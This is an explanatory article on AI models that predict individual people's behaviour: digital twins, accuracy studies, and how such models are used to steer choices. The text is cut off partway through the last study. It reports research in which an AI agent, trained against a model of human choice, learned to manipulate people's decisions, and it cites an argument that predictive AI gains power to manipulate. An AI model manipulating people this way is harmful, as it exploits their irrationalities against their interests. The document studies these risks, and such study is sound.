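# Power over people from AI models of their individual behaviour

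## What it is to model one person's behaviour

A model of an individual's behaviour is a computer program that predicts what one particular person will do in a given situation. Online shops, advertisers and social media companies have used simple versions for years to recommend what each person is likely to click or buy. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let developers build such models from interviews, emails and screenshots as well as from clicks. A model can serve the person it describes, for instance as part of an assistant tailored to its user's habits, or it can serve someone else. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI that can predict how people will react can also work out how best to manipulate them, and that this gives it power whether or not its goals match theirs.

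### Behavioural policies

The rule by which a person acts is that person's *behavioural policy*, and the usual symbol for it is π. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, and it has nothing to do with government. In full:

π(action | situation, history)

This is the probability that the person takes the action, given the present situation and what has happened to the person before.

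Take a shopper looking at a coat in an online shop (the numbers are invented). At full price the shopper buys with probability 0.2. If the page also carries a notice reading "last one left", the probability is 0.6:

- π(buy | full price, history) = 0.2
- π(buy | full price and notice, history) = 0.6

The remaining probability in each case is that the shopper leaves without the coat. These probabilities also depend on the shopper's history. Suppose the shopper once bought an item under such a notice and then saw the same notice beside the same item for another week. The page looks the same, but the second number might now be 0.25.

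Policies are usually probabilistic because people do not always act the same way twice, and because an observer never sees the whole situation (the shopper may be tired, or may have been paid that morning). An observer will find it hard to tell these two causes apart. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a simpler policy, in which each state leads to exactly one action. The paper notes that this can be used in place of a probabilistic one, for example if the state description includes the whole history.

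A *policy model* is a machine-learned approximation of a person's policy, and some of its errors matter more than others. For example, a model that estimated the shopper's two probabilities as 0.3 and 0.5 would be wrong about both, but a shop using it would still decide correctly whether to show the notice.

### People in general, a type of person, one person

The figures 0.2 and 0.6 could describe the average visitor to the shop, the average bargain hunter, or this particular shopper. An average need not describe anybody. If 60 per cent of visitors always buy after seeing the notice and 40 per cent never do, the average probability is 0.6, but no visitor has that probability. The average is enough to decide whether to show the notice to everyone, but deciding which visitors to show it to requires estimates for narrower groups or individuals.

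Chess is an unusually clean case because moves are recorded and players differ in measurable ways. Maia-2 is a neural network that predicts the move a human would play rather than the best move. It sorts players into 11 rating bands and so models types of player, not individuals. Each band has an embedding, a list of numbers that shifts the network's predictions towards that group's play. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) adapted Maia-2 to model individuals. They first gave separate embeddings to a set of players with long records and retrained the network to respond to these finer differences. For each new player, they then started from the embedding of a similar known player, or of the player's rating band, and adjusted only that embedding. Twenty games were enough for a gain that had previously required 5,000. Nearly all of the finished model is shared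 knowledge of how people play chess, and only a very small part is specific to one player.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) point out in *Synthetic Personalities* that researchers can combine models of individuals into a model of any market segment they define, but cannot separate a model of a segment into models of its members.

A model built to represent one person may capture only how people behave in general. One check is to swap the names on several people's models and see whether they then match the real people less well. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) trained "behavioral policies" for eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen, leaving out the games they had played against each other, and then had the models play one another. With one of the two training methods, the openings in these artificial games matched the real ones best when every model was given its own player's name, out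 of all 40,320 possible assignments. Models of personality often do worse. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many configurations with a low average error still gave answers close to the population average, which is possible because most people are near the average on most traits.

A general model can also predict an individual's behaviour, without a separate model of that person, if its input includes the person's own history. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model, Centaur, on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. They tested it on people who were not in the training data, predicting each choice from the choices the same person had already made. Nothing in Centaur stands for any of these people; the function π is the same for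 everyone, and only the history differs.

Large platforms use one shared model to predict the behaviour of many individuals. *PinFM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single network at Pinterest, with more than 20 billion parameters, that takes in a user's past actions and helps predict which items the user will engage with next. Pinterest uses it for more than half a billion people. According to *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026), from the advertising company Teads, shared models of this kind have become standard in industrial recommender systems. Many of the ad requests Teads receives come without a browsing history, and for those the model can use only general patterns across people, pages and devices. The predictions are personal because they draw on each person's record, so a company that deleted every individual model but kept the records would lose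 very little of its ability to predict what each person will do.

### Building a policy model

Researchers build policy models in three main ways, which differ in what they need from the person.

The most direct way to model one person's behaviour is to fit a small neural network to a long record of their decisions. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) did this for animals and people in simple reward games, such as choosing repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drift. At each step the network takes in the last action, the state it led to and the reward. It then updates a handful of internal numbers that summarise the past, and uses them to compute a probability for every available action. Training adjusts the network to make the subject's actual choices as probable as possible. One to four of these internal numbers were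 often enough for animals, while modelling people in more complex tasks took 5 to 20.

These networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject before they beat conventional psychological models, and the human experiments provided only 150 to 200. So Ji-An and colleagues trained a large "teacher" network on all the subjects together, with each choice labelled by subject. They then trained a small "student" network for each subject to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. As in chess, data from other people makes up for having little data on this one. The method produces a policy that fits the definition exactly, but only for a game with a few possible moves.

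**Interviews and surveys.** A *digital twin* is a policy model, usually a language model supplied with a real person's answers or records, that responds as that person would. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the common method, which is to give someone a long survey, supply a language model with the transcript, and ask it for that person's answers to questions left out of the transcript. One widely used dataset has 500 questions for building each twin and 88 for testing it. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe another design, in which an AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for two hours each and the researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words, directly into the prompt.

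A language model can simulate a specific person without being modified. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) prints the instructions for one set of twins. They assign the model the role of a specific human, supply that person's answers, and add: "Use it as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy." The study ran its model at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most likely next word. At that setting, a perfect twin of the shopper would decline the coat every time at full price and buy it every time after the notice. Its answers would not show the probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. To recover them, a researcher would have to sample many answers at a higher temperature or ask the model for the probabilities directly.

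Most twins so far have been built from surveys designed for the purpose. Kinzinger and Hartmann instead used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, because it resembles the data companies already hold in customer databases and loyalty schemes. If this works, a firm can build a twin of someone who was never interviewed. Researchers disagree about how much personal data helps. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that supplying it did not improve predictions of individuals.

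**Conversations and logs.** The third way uses records that people leave behind while doing something else. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained classifiers to sort the users into three levels on each personality trait. The classifiers beat chance in several cases. Getting from a trait to a policy, for example from "highly extraverted" to "will buy the coat", takes a second model that links traits to actions. Everyone with the same scores then gets the same prediction, so the result is again a model of a type of person.

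A model of a person can consist of specific written statements about them. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model turns screenshots and emails into sentences about the user, each with a confidence score. An invitation on the screen produces "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a score of 1.0, and a sentence saying that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, which scores only 0.4. The system revises the sentences as new material arrives, and other programs can look them up.

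A model can also predict a person's next action directly, without a description of the person. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues recorded a month of phone use by 20 people. Their model, LongNAP, takes in a user's recent actions, searches its own earlier notes on that user, and writes a prediction of what the user will do next. Training needs no questionnaire, because the researchers compare each prediction with what the user then did.

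### Wanting the coat and fearing to miss it

All these methods aim to capture what a person does, but not why. To explain why, theorists split the policy into two parts. A person's *preferences*, R, are what the person values, written as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. The *planner*, p, is the process that turns preferences into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann write this as p(R) = π, where π is the policy that the planner produces from the preferences. Gorman and Armstrong define irrationality as the planner's departure from a perfectly rational planner, so a person's *irrationalities* are all the ways in which their planner falls short of this standard, from forgetfulness to panic.

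The shopper shows why the split matters. Economists and computer scientists often assume that people are rational apart from some noise, so that an option's probability grows with the exponential of its value. For a choice between buying and leaving this gives

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of buying − value of leaving))

Here are two shoppers, again with invented numbers, where zero is the value of going without the coat and the notice is true.

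| | Wants the coat | Fears missing out |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying at full price | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| Value of leaving, no notice | 3.4 | 0 |
| Value of leaving, with notice | 1.6 | 0 |
| Extra push to buy from alarm at the notice | 0 | 1.8 |
| Probability of buying, no notice | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of buying, with notice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first shopper wants the coat and has been waiting for a sale. The notice makes waiting less attractive, so buying becomes sensible. The second shopper does not want the coat at this price. The notice doesn't change what this shopper values, but it triggers an alarm in the planner that adds 1.8 in favour of buying. The policies are identical, so a perfect policy model would be the same for both shoppers, and the shop would earn the same from each. But buying leaves the first shopper better off and the second worse off.

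Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in general, no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to determine which pair of preferences and planner produced it. The shop could watch who returns the coat, for example, but a return can be a second impulse as easily as a considered judgement.

Inferring preferences from behaviour is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that watches what its owners eat to learn their preferences and keep the kitchen stocked. If the owners always finish the crisps, a pantry that relies on behaviour will order more, even if they wish they ate fewer. The paper notes that recommender systems have the same problem, because they predict clicks to infer what people prefer, and people can click mindlessly.

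Some developers now try to recover the motive as well. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. An assistant that copied her habits would do more of the homework. The paper's system has a language model group observations from different days and programs, especially ones in tension with each other, and propose a motive that would explain them. In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, its inferences scored higher for depth than those of the General User Model from Shaikh and Horvitz's group (1.17 against −0.37), but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The proof still applies to such a system, so whatever it gets right about motives must come partly from assumptions about people that the language model acquired in training.

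The coat example leaves three questions. How closely can the shop estimate the true values of 0.2 and 0.6 for one named person? If its estimates are close, can it use the difference between them to make a sale that would not otherwise have happened? And who gains power from that, when only the shop has a model of the other?

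## How accurately AI can predict a particular person

To measure how closely a model estimates one shopper's probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, a researcher would have to offer that shopper the same coat many times, but each offer would change the history that affects the next response. So researchers usually ask a person many different questions once each, have the model answer them as that person, and count the matches.

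### Normalised accuracy

People do not match themselves perfectly either. When they take the same survey again two weeks later they change some of their answers, because they have reconsidered, or misread a question, or never had a firm view. *Normalised accuracy* allows for this:

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the model matches / share that the person repeats

If a person repeats 80 per cent of their answers and the model matches 68 per cent, the normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

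The score of 85 per cent overstates how much the model knows about the person, because it includes credit for answers that most people give. Suppose a person repeats 80 per cent of their own answers when asked again, and gives the most common answer to 60 per cent of the questions. A program that knew nothing about the person and always chose the most common answer would score 0.60 / 0.80, or 75 per cent. The model's score means that it matched 68 per cent of the person's answers, so it covered only 8 of the 20 percentage points between that program and the person's own consistency.

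A model can also score above 1.0, so the retest is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit on accuracy. The shopper who buys with probability 0.6 after seeing the notice does the same thing on two independent occasions with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that always predicts a purchase is right 60 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.6/0.52, or about 1.15, even though it never predicts the occasions when the shopper does not buy.

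### What a two-hour interview adds

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built an AI interviewer that questioned 1,052 Americans. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

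The researchers then gave a language model different amounts of information about each person and had it answer in that person's place. The information ranged from only age, gender, race and political leaning to the whole interview and the person's survey answers, except the answer the model had to predict. Before scoring, the researchers removed 27 survey questions that the interview had asked in nearly the same words, which left 150.

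The paper's original version used GPT-4o and reported normalised accuracies of 0.83 from interviews, 0.86 with surveys added, and 0.74 from demographics alone. Other researchers still quote these figures, but the team has since corrected the last one to 0.71, and in 2026 it repeated the whole analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the 2026 results. Its last column, calculated from the study's percentages, places each method on a scale where 0 per cent is the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and 100 per cent is the accuracy of the person's own retest.

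| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The score of 0.77 for demographics is close to what a program would get by giving all 1,052 people the same answers. Only the gain above that baseline reflects knowledge of an individual, so the 12 points between 60.4 and 72.8 are more informative than the headline score of 0.92. The interview still does well by this stricter standard, covering half the distance from the baseline to a perfect score of 1. The interview and survey together cover two thirds.

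Some of that gain comes from finding answers already in the interview. Using a language model to label the transcripts of 200 participants, Park and colleagues found that an interview states the answer to about one survey question in ten, even after removing duplicates, and states or implies the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who says they have lived on disability benefits for 17 years has implied that they have no supervisor at work. The interviews stated or implied 70 per cent of the answers about facts and behaviours, but 26 per cent of those about political attitudes and votes. On questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied, the model still did 5 points better with the interview than with demographics.

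The survey answers raise a similar worry, since the model could see a person's answers to closely related questions. In an earlier check with GPT-4o on 100 participants, the researchers withheld the block of questions around the one they wanted to predict, and accuracy fell from 64.3 to 60.2 per cent. Predictions from demographics were 56.2 per cent accurate in the full sample. So roughly half of the accuracy that the survey answers added over demographics came from neighbouring questions on the same topic.

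Removing a random 80 per cent of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so much less than two hours of talk would have been enough. On a subset of 50 people, with the same instructions, accuracy was 5 points higher with GPT-6.1 Sol than with GPT-4o. When the team trained a smaller open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the questions being predicted, it reached 75.2 per cent, about four fifths of the distance. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they collected the data before founding it.

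### The same people, new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes the best-known public data set for building digital twins, which covers 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions over four sessions, taking almost two and a half hours on average. The first twins built from it predicted withheld answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy, about 88 per cent of the rate at which people gave the same answers when retested. The test did not compare the twins with predictions from demographics alone, so it could not show how much of their accuracy depended on knowing the individual.

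In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), including Toubia, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. For comparison, each person's twin, a copy of GPT-4.1 supplied with that person's earlier answers, took the same studies. Many of the studies' questions were new, so they could not have appeared in the model's training data.

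The accuracy score measures how close a predicted answer is to the person's actual answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 when the person said 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629. The model scored 0.734 with no personal information, 0.746 with demographics and 0.748 with the full record of more than 500 answers. The difference between the last two scores is too small to distinguish from chance.

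A prediction can be close to a person's answer and still miss how that person compares with others. In the paper's example, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics both answer 3, while twins built from full records answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, so the two pairs are equally accurate, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control. *Correlation* measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Averaged over the outcomes, it was 0.08 with no personal information, 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with full records.

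Correlation is the more relevant measure for somebody deciding whom to approach. A shop that can offer a discount to only a tenth of its visitors needs to rank them by how likely they are to buy, but doesn't need each person's exact probability. The personal record improved the ranking, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

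They also describe five ways in which the twins distorted the people they stood for:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of the unmodified model than to those of the person.
- **Stereotyping.** A twin with the full record still answered much like one that had only demographics.
- **Uneven representation.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
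- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than their counterparts did, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily, and saw online targeting as less of an intrusion on their privacy.
- **Excessive rationality.** Twins knew facts that their counterparts did not, and fell for fewer of the usual errors of judgement.

The last distortion matters most for power, because it means that twins are poor at reproducing the irrationalities in a person's planner, which a manipulator would most like to know. For instance, people tend to stay with whatever option is preselected. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous version of the experiment but not at all in a new one, probably because the model's training data described the famous one. A twin might well also fail to predict that a shopper will panic on seeing "last one left".

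These results seem at first to conflict with the interview study, in which simulations given interview and survey data agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation only 64 per cent. Peng's team found the opposite pattern. A better model may account for some of the difference, since Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model used in the twin study. But Peng's team also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the twin data, and the highest correlation from any variant was 0.232. The choice of questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey and the interviewer both asked about politics, religion, work and family. A person's views on these subjects tend to be related, whereas a personality test and a few puzzles are little help in predicting how the same person will rate the creativity of an idea.

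Peng's team in effect tested this explanation by replacing the language model with a conventional prediction algorithm. They trained it separately for each outcome, using the full personal records and up to 650 other participants' actual answers to the question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, so much of the shortfall comes from the data. More than 500 answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences do not determine what a person will do in an unrelated task, at least not in a way that either method could find.

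### Records that already exist

Two studies from 2026 tested twins built from long-running household surveys, one Dutch and one the German panel already described.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas of 500 people in a Dutch panel from answers given before 2023. They then predicted the same people's answers from 2023, counting only exact matches. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent with no personal information, 50.7 per cent with 34 background facts such as age, income and household type, and 53.1 per cent when it could also look up relevant earlier answers. All the personal information together therefore added about 5 percentage points. The personas did best on questions that most people answer alike and on people with common patterns of answers. They did worst on rare answers and unusual people, where predictions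 most need personal information.

On the German panel, the best twins that Kinzinger and Hartmann built reached an accuracy of 78.8 per cent, and the best correlation was 0.590. The accuracy cannot be compared with the Dutch 53.1 per cent, because it uses the distance measure, which gives most of the credit for a near miss. The correlation is more impressive, at three times the correlation in the funhouse study. But the material for the twins and the test questions came from the same survey, and much of it covered work, family, household equipment and the use of time, where one answer can often be predicted from another.

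In the German study, more information about a person improved accuracy with diminishing returns, and the most informative three quarters of the questions gave most of the benefit. Accuracy was also higher with the raw list of questions and answers than with a written portrait of the person. Jia's team found a similar but smaller effect, with GPT-5.4's accuracy rising from 52.1 to 53.1 per cent when it could consult the original answers as well as a summary. A summary keeps what its writer thought important, and may omit details needed to predict a later answer.

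### Predicting the average and predicting the person

Language models are much better at predicting how a group will respond on average than how a particular person will. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. In the interview study, too, the simulated effects in the five experiments had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones when the model had both interviews and surveys. However, the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large, and the correlation is a rough figure because it is based on only five experiments.

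A model can correctly predict a group effect without predicting how individuals in the group differ. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the people who saw the same version of a question would leave each version's average unchanged but remove any link between a person's answers and their twin's.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found an experiment in which digital twins, AI models of particular people, reproduced an average effect but not the differences between individuals. It was one of 12 classic experiments they took from the Twin-2K-500 collection, each comparing two versions of a question. This one tested the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses. The twins reproduced the effect well, with a standardised size of 0.94, compared with 0.76 among people. The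 researchers then subtracted from each answer the average for everyone who had seen the same version. The correlation between people's remaining differences and their twins' was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no indication of who would be above or below average.

The median across the experiments was 0.028, and only two experiments exceeded 0.10. The highest value, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins got the direction of the group effect wrong. So twins can have some success at predicting individuals while failing to predict the group effect, or the reverse.

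These correlations limit how far researchers can replace participants with twins. If the correlation is ρ, even unlimited twin answers can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most a fraction ρ². To make up for a sample that is 10 per cent too small, ρ² must exceed 0.1, so the correlation must exceed about 0.32. No experiment's correlation came near that, and the twins never made up the shortfall in 500 simulations of each experiment at its original sample size.

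The twins in this first test came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so Wang and colleagues also ran a test more favourable to the models. They asked six models, some of them newer, to predict how Democrats and Republicans rate each other and how they think the other side rates them, which are questions where a person's party has an obvious bearing on the answer. GPT-5.4 was best at telling individuals apart, with an average correlation of 0.22. In each of three model families, the later version predicted group differences more accurately, but in one family, Qwen, the individual correlation fell slightly, from 0.195 to 0.187. Better predictions of group averages are therefore weak evidence that a model has improved at predicting individuals.

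Centaur, the model trained on 160 psychology experiments, sits between the two. It predicts single choices, and Kinzinger and Hartmann say it works even on new kinds of task. But a person's next choice in a learning game depends heavily on how people generally learn such games and on what that person just did in the game. The model can use both without knowing what distinguishes the person in the rest of life. Peng's team got worse results when they based their twins on Centaur than when they used GPT-4.1. They suggest the cause may have been the older language model Centaur is built on, or the way they formatted the data.

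### What people say and what they do

Nearly all of these scores measure how well AI predicts what people say, including when they report whether they voted or rate how willing they would be to share an article. Someone who wants to influence purchases or votes needs to predict what people actually do.

The games in the interview study come closer, because participants could earn up to ten dollars more depending on their choices. In one game they divided money with another player, and in others they decided how much to entrust to someone or put into a common fund. When the team compared participants within each game, the correlation between how much people gave and how much their simulations gave averaged 0.09. The first version of the study had reported a normalised score of 0.66, based on a correlation computed within each person across the five games. People are generally more generous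 in some of these games than in others, so a model that reproduces this pattern will get a positive correlation for almost everybody.

The newer model did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, its choices differed from the real ones by 0.27 on average when it had only demographics and by 0.29 when it had the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people made the choices a second time, they differed from their own first choices by 0.21, so there was something stable to predict, but the two-hour life history interview did not reveal it. A model that searched the transcripts for anything that might indicate how a person would play found a basis for a guess in 5.5 per cent of cases. The simulations also tended towards the choices that earn the most money, as Peng's twins tended towards the rational answer.

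By contrast, the model predicted personality well, even though it was given none of the person's answers about the trait in question. On a five-point scale, predicting the average for everyone gave an error of 0.65, while using the person's interview and surveys together reduced it to 0.47. When people retook the questionnaire, their own answers differed by 0.30. How people describe themselves in conversation is a good guide to their questionnaire answers, but seems to be a poor guide to what they do with ten dollars.

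The models that do predict behaviour, such as the chess models, the reward-game networks, Pinterest's system and LongNAP, learn from records of the same kind of behaviour. Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour to their interviews to overcome the failure on the games. If they are right, an online shop with years of purchase history should predict a customer's next purchase better than a researcher who has heard the customer's life story. The shop's advantage would be limited to the kinds of behaviour it records, just as a model trained only on chess moves can't predict which coat a player will buy.

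### Situations outside the record

Even a perfect record of conduct has this limit, and the two shoppers from the coat example show why. In the two situations that the shop has observed, full price with and without the notice, they behave identically. Now suppose the shop announces, truthfully, that the coat will never go on sale. The first shopper had been waiting for a sale, and waiting is now pointless. The value of leaving falls from 3.4 to 0, the value of going without the coat, and the probability of buying rises to

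1 / (1 + e^−2.0) ≈ 0.88

The second shopper never wanted the coat at this price and is not alarmed by the announcement, so the probability stays at 0.2. A model trained only on the two observed situations has no data that distinguishes the shoppers, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Recording another thousand visits of the same kind would not help.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerned motives. In a new situation, behaviour is uncertain too, because motives that fit a person's past behaviour equally well lead to different actions.

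Bellot, Richens and Everitt studied how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in one environment after seeing its behaviour only in another (*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025). They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, and they derive bounds on what it may do in the new environment. Where the bounds allow several actions, further observation in the old environment cannot settle which one the agent will take. The paper is about AI systems, but a person who acts on beliefs about the world is hard to predict for the same reason.

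An observer can infer more by adding assumptions, and a language model has learned many from what people have written about why they do things. These assumptions are presumably how it can predict a person's answer to a question nobody has asked them before. The funhouse study gives some indication of how accurate they are for individuals. Otherwise, the shop can tell its shoppers apart only by asking them why they buy or by making the announcement and watching what they do.

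## How a model of choice is used to steer choices

*Steering* means choosing what to show, offer or pay a person so that the person acts as the chooser wants. A shop that only forecasts its sales needs to know how often a shopper will buy. To steer the shopper, it needs to know how much difference its own action makes. For the notice on the coat, this is

π(buy | full price and notice, history) − π(buy | full price, history) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

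A model can forecast well and still get this difference wrong. Suppose the notice has appeared on only 2 per cent of the shopper's visits. A model that ignores notices and always gives a probability of 0.2 is exactly right about the other 98 per cent, so it forecasts almost as well as a perfect model. But its estimate of the notice's effect is zero.

A model can also overestimate the effect. Suppose the shop has shown the notice only when stock was low, and stock runs low mainly on attractive coats. Sales are higher with the notice partly because those coats are attractive. A model fitted to these records will forecast sales correctly while the shop keeps this practice, but it will overestimate how much the notice would raise sales of an unpopular coat.

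### Good forecasts, wrong effects

To measure how much forecasting people's choices can differ from knowing how a change would affect them, a researcher needs people whose true policies are known, so Xie (2026) simulated them in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*. Each simulated person chose 200 times among four options whose payoffs drifted. In the purest version of the task, choices depended only on past rewards, except for some that were random. Xie fitted several neural networks to the choices of 1,000 simulated people and tested them on 250 others.

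The best network, a version of the language model Llama, gave an average probability of 0.68 to the choice the simulated person made, compared with 0.70 for the true policy and 0.25 for blind guessing. (These are geometric means, calculated from Xie's scores.) Another copy of Llama, trained without data on rewards, still reached 0.62, because a person's past choices partly reflect the rewards that led to them.

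Xie then replaced each simulated person's past rewards with somebody else's, leaving the past choices unchanged. Under the true policy, the typical probability of the recorded choice fell from 0.70 to 0.09. In the Llama model it fell only from 0.68 to 0.56. The Llama model forecast choices almost perfectly but badly underestimated how much the rewards mattered. A textbook learning model with two adjustable numbers forecast worse than any of the networks, at 0.57, yet its probabilities changed more like the true policy's.

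Simple models do not always have this advantage. In another task, in which simulated people searched a grid of 25 squares for rewards, Llama did better than the textbook model on both counts. Xie was studying whether such models explain behaviour, and the test replayed old choices instead of letting the simulated people respond to their new rewards. But anyone who uses rewards to steer choices relies on how a model responds when rewards change, and accuracy scores like those in the previous section do not measure that response.

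### Covariate shift

*Covariate shift* is a change in the situations a model is applied to while the rule it approximates stays the same. *General Social Agents* (2025) gives the example of a game in which one player splits a sum of money with another. A model fitted to games with $20 may fail when the sum is $5.

Steering causes covariate shift because it is meant to put people into situations that would not otherwise have arisen. The shop's records come from a time when the notice was rare. If the shop acts on its model and puts the notice on every page, its customers will soon have seen dozens of "last one left" notices on coats that never ran out. The shopper described earlier, who had seen one such notice stay up for a week, bought with probability 0.25 instead of 0.6. That shopper's policy has not changed, since π always gave 0.25 for such a history, but the model was fitted without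 any examples of one.

Searching for the best way to steer choices makes this worse. A program that uses a model to find the most effective offer will favour offers with very large predicted effects, and some of those predictions will be large only because they are wrong.

One safeguard is to stay near ordinary conditions. Bellot and colleagues, whose bounds on an agent's behaviour in new environments were discussed in the last section, consider what happens when somebody sets a variable to a fixed value, for example by giving patients a drug that controls their blood pressure. Broadly, an observer can rule out more of the agent's possible decisions if that value was already common in the data. The result assumes that the agent acts optimally on its model of the world, so it applies only loosely to people.

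A more practical safeguard is to randomly vary, before fitting the model, whatever one intends to manipulate. A shop that shows the notice to randomly chosen visitors can estimate the notice's average effect by comparing them with the other visitors, without being misled by the quality of the coats. This comparison still does not show how visitors would respond after a month of notices on every page.

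### An agent trained against a model of people

The clearest demonstration that a learned model of choice can be used to steer people is the three-step method in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020).

1. **Fit a model.** The researchers train a recurrent neural network on the choices that people made in an ordinary version of a task. Like the small networks of Ji-An and colleagues, it keeps a running summary of the person's history and predicts the next action from it.
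2. **Train a second agent against the model.** The researchers freeze the network and let a reinforcement learning agent "play" against it. The agent controls the rewards or the images in the task. It earns points whenever the network does what the researchers want, and by trial and error it learns which sequences work.
3. **Use the agent on new people.** The network no longer makes choices. It follows the real person's choices and keeps its summary of them up to date, and the agent reads this summary to decide what the person gets next.

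The model makes the second step possible. The team tried up to a million training iterations for a single agent, which would be impractical with people, who take a second or more over each choice.

This kind of steering is *closed-loop*, meaning it adjusts after each of the person's responses. *Open-loop* steering follows a plan fixed in advance. In both cases, the team's network modelled how people in general play the task, not any one individual. It adapted to a person only by keeping track of their history, as Centaur does. Dezfouli and colleagues used a tiny network, with three to ten internal units depending on the task.

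In each of 100 rounds, participants picked the left or the right square and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the agent set whether each square would pay. It was meant to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The network had learned from 484 people whose rewards followed schedules fixed in advance. In Dezfouli and colleagues' test of the agent, 157 new people chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

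The agent did this by controlling which rewards people found. It put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Once someone had settled on the target, the agent rewarded them only occasionally, which was enough to keep them there and saved rewards for later. If they switched away, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back. In simulations, some players tended to try the other square once and then return. For these players, the agent left that square empty during the visit and placed a reward there immediately afterwards, when the player had just gone back to the target.

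The go/no-go task tests self-control. Participants saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press the space bar for nine out of ten, but hold back for the rest. The agent could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about how the participant was doing. The network had learned from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. Another 139 people faced the agent's order and made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The agent put more of the "hold back" shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to slip, but not so many that people would become alert again. The increase of 2.2 errors is statistically solid but small, at about 0.6 per hundred shapes.

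In each of ten rounds of the trust game, an investor receives 20 units and may give any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount given, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Participants played the investor, and an agent played the trustee. The team trained the network on data from 232 people who had received random repayments, then trained two agents against it. One learned to earn as much as possible, and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

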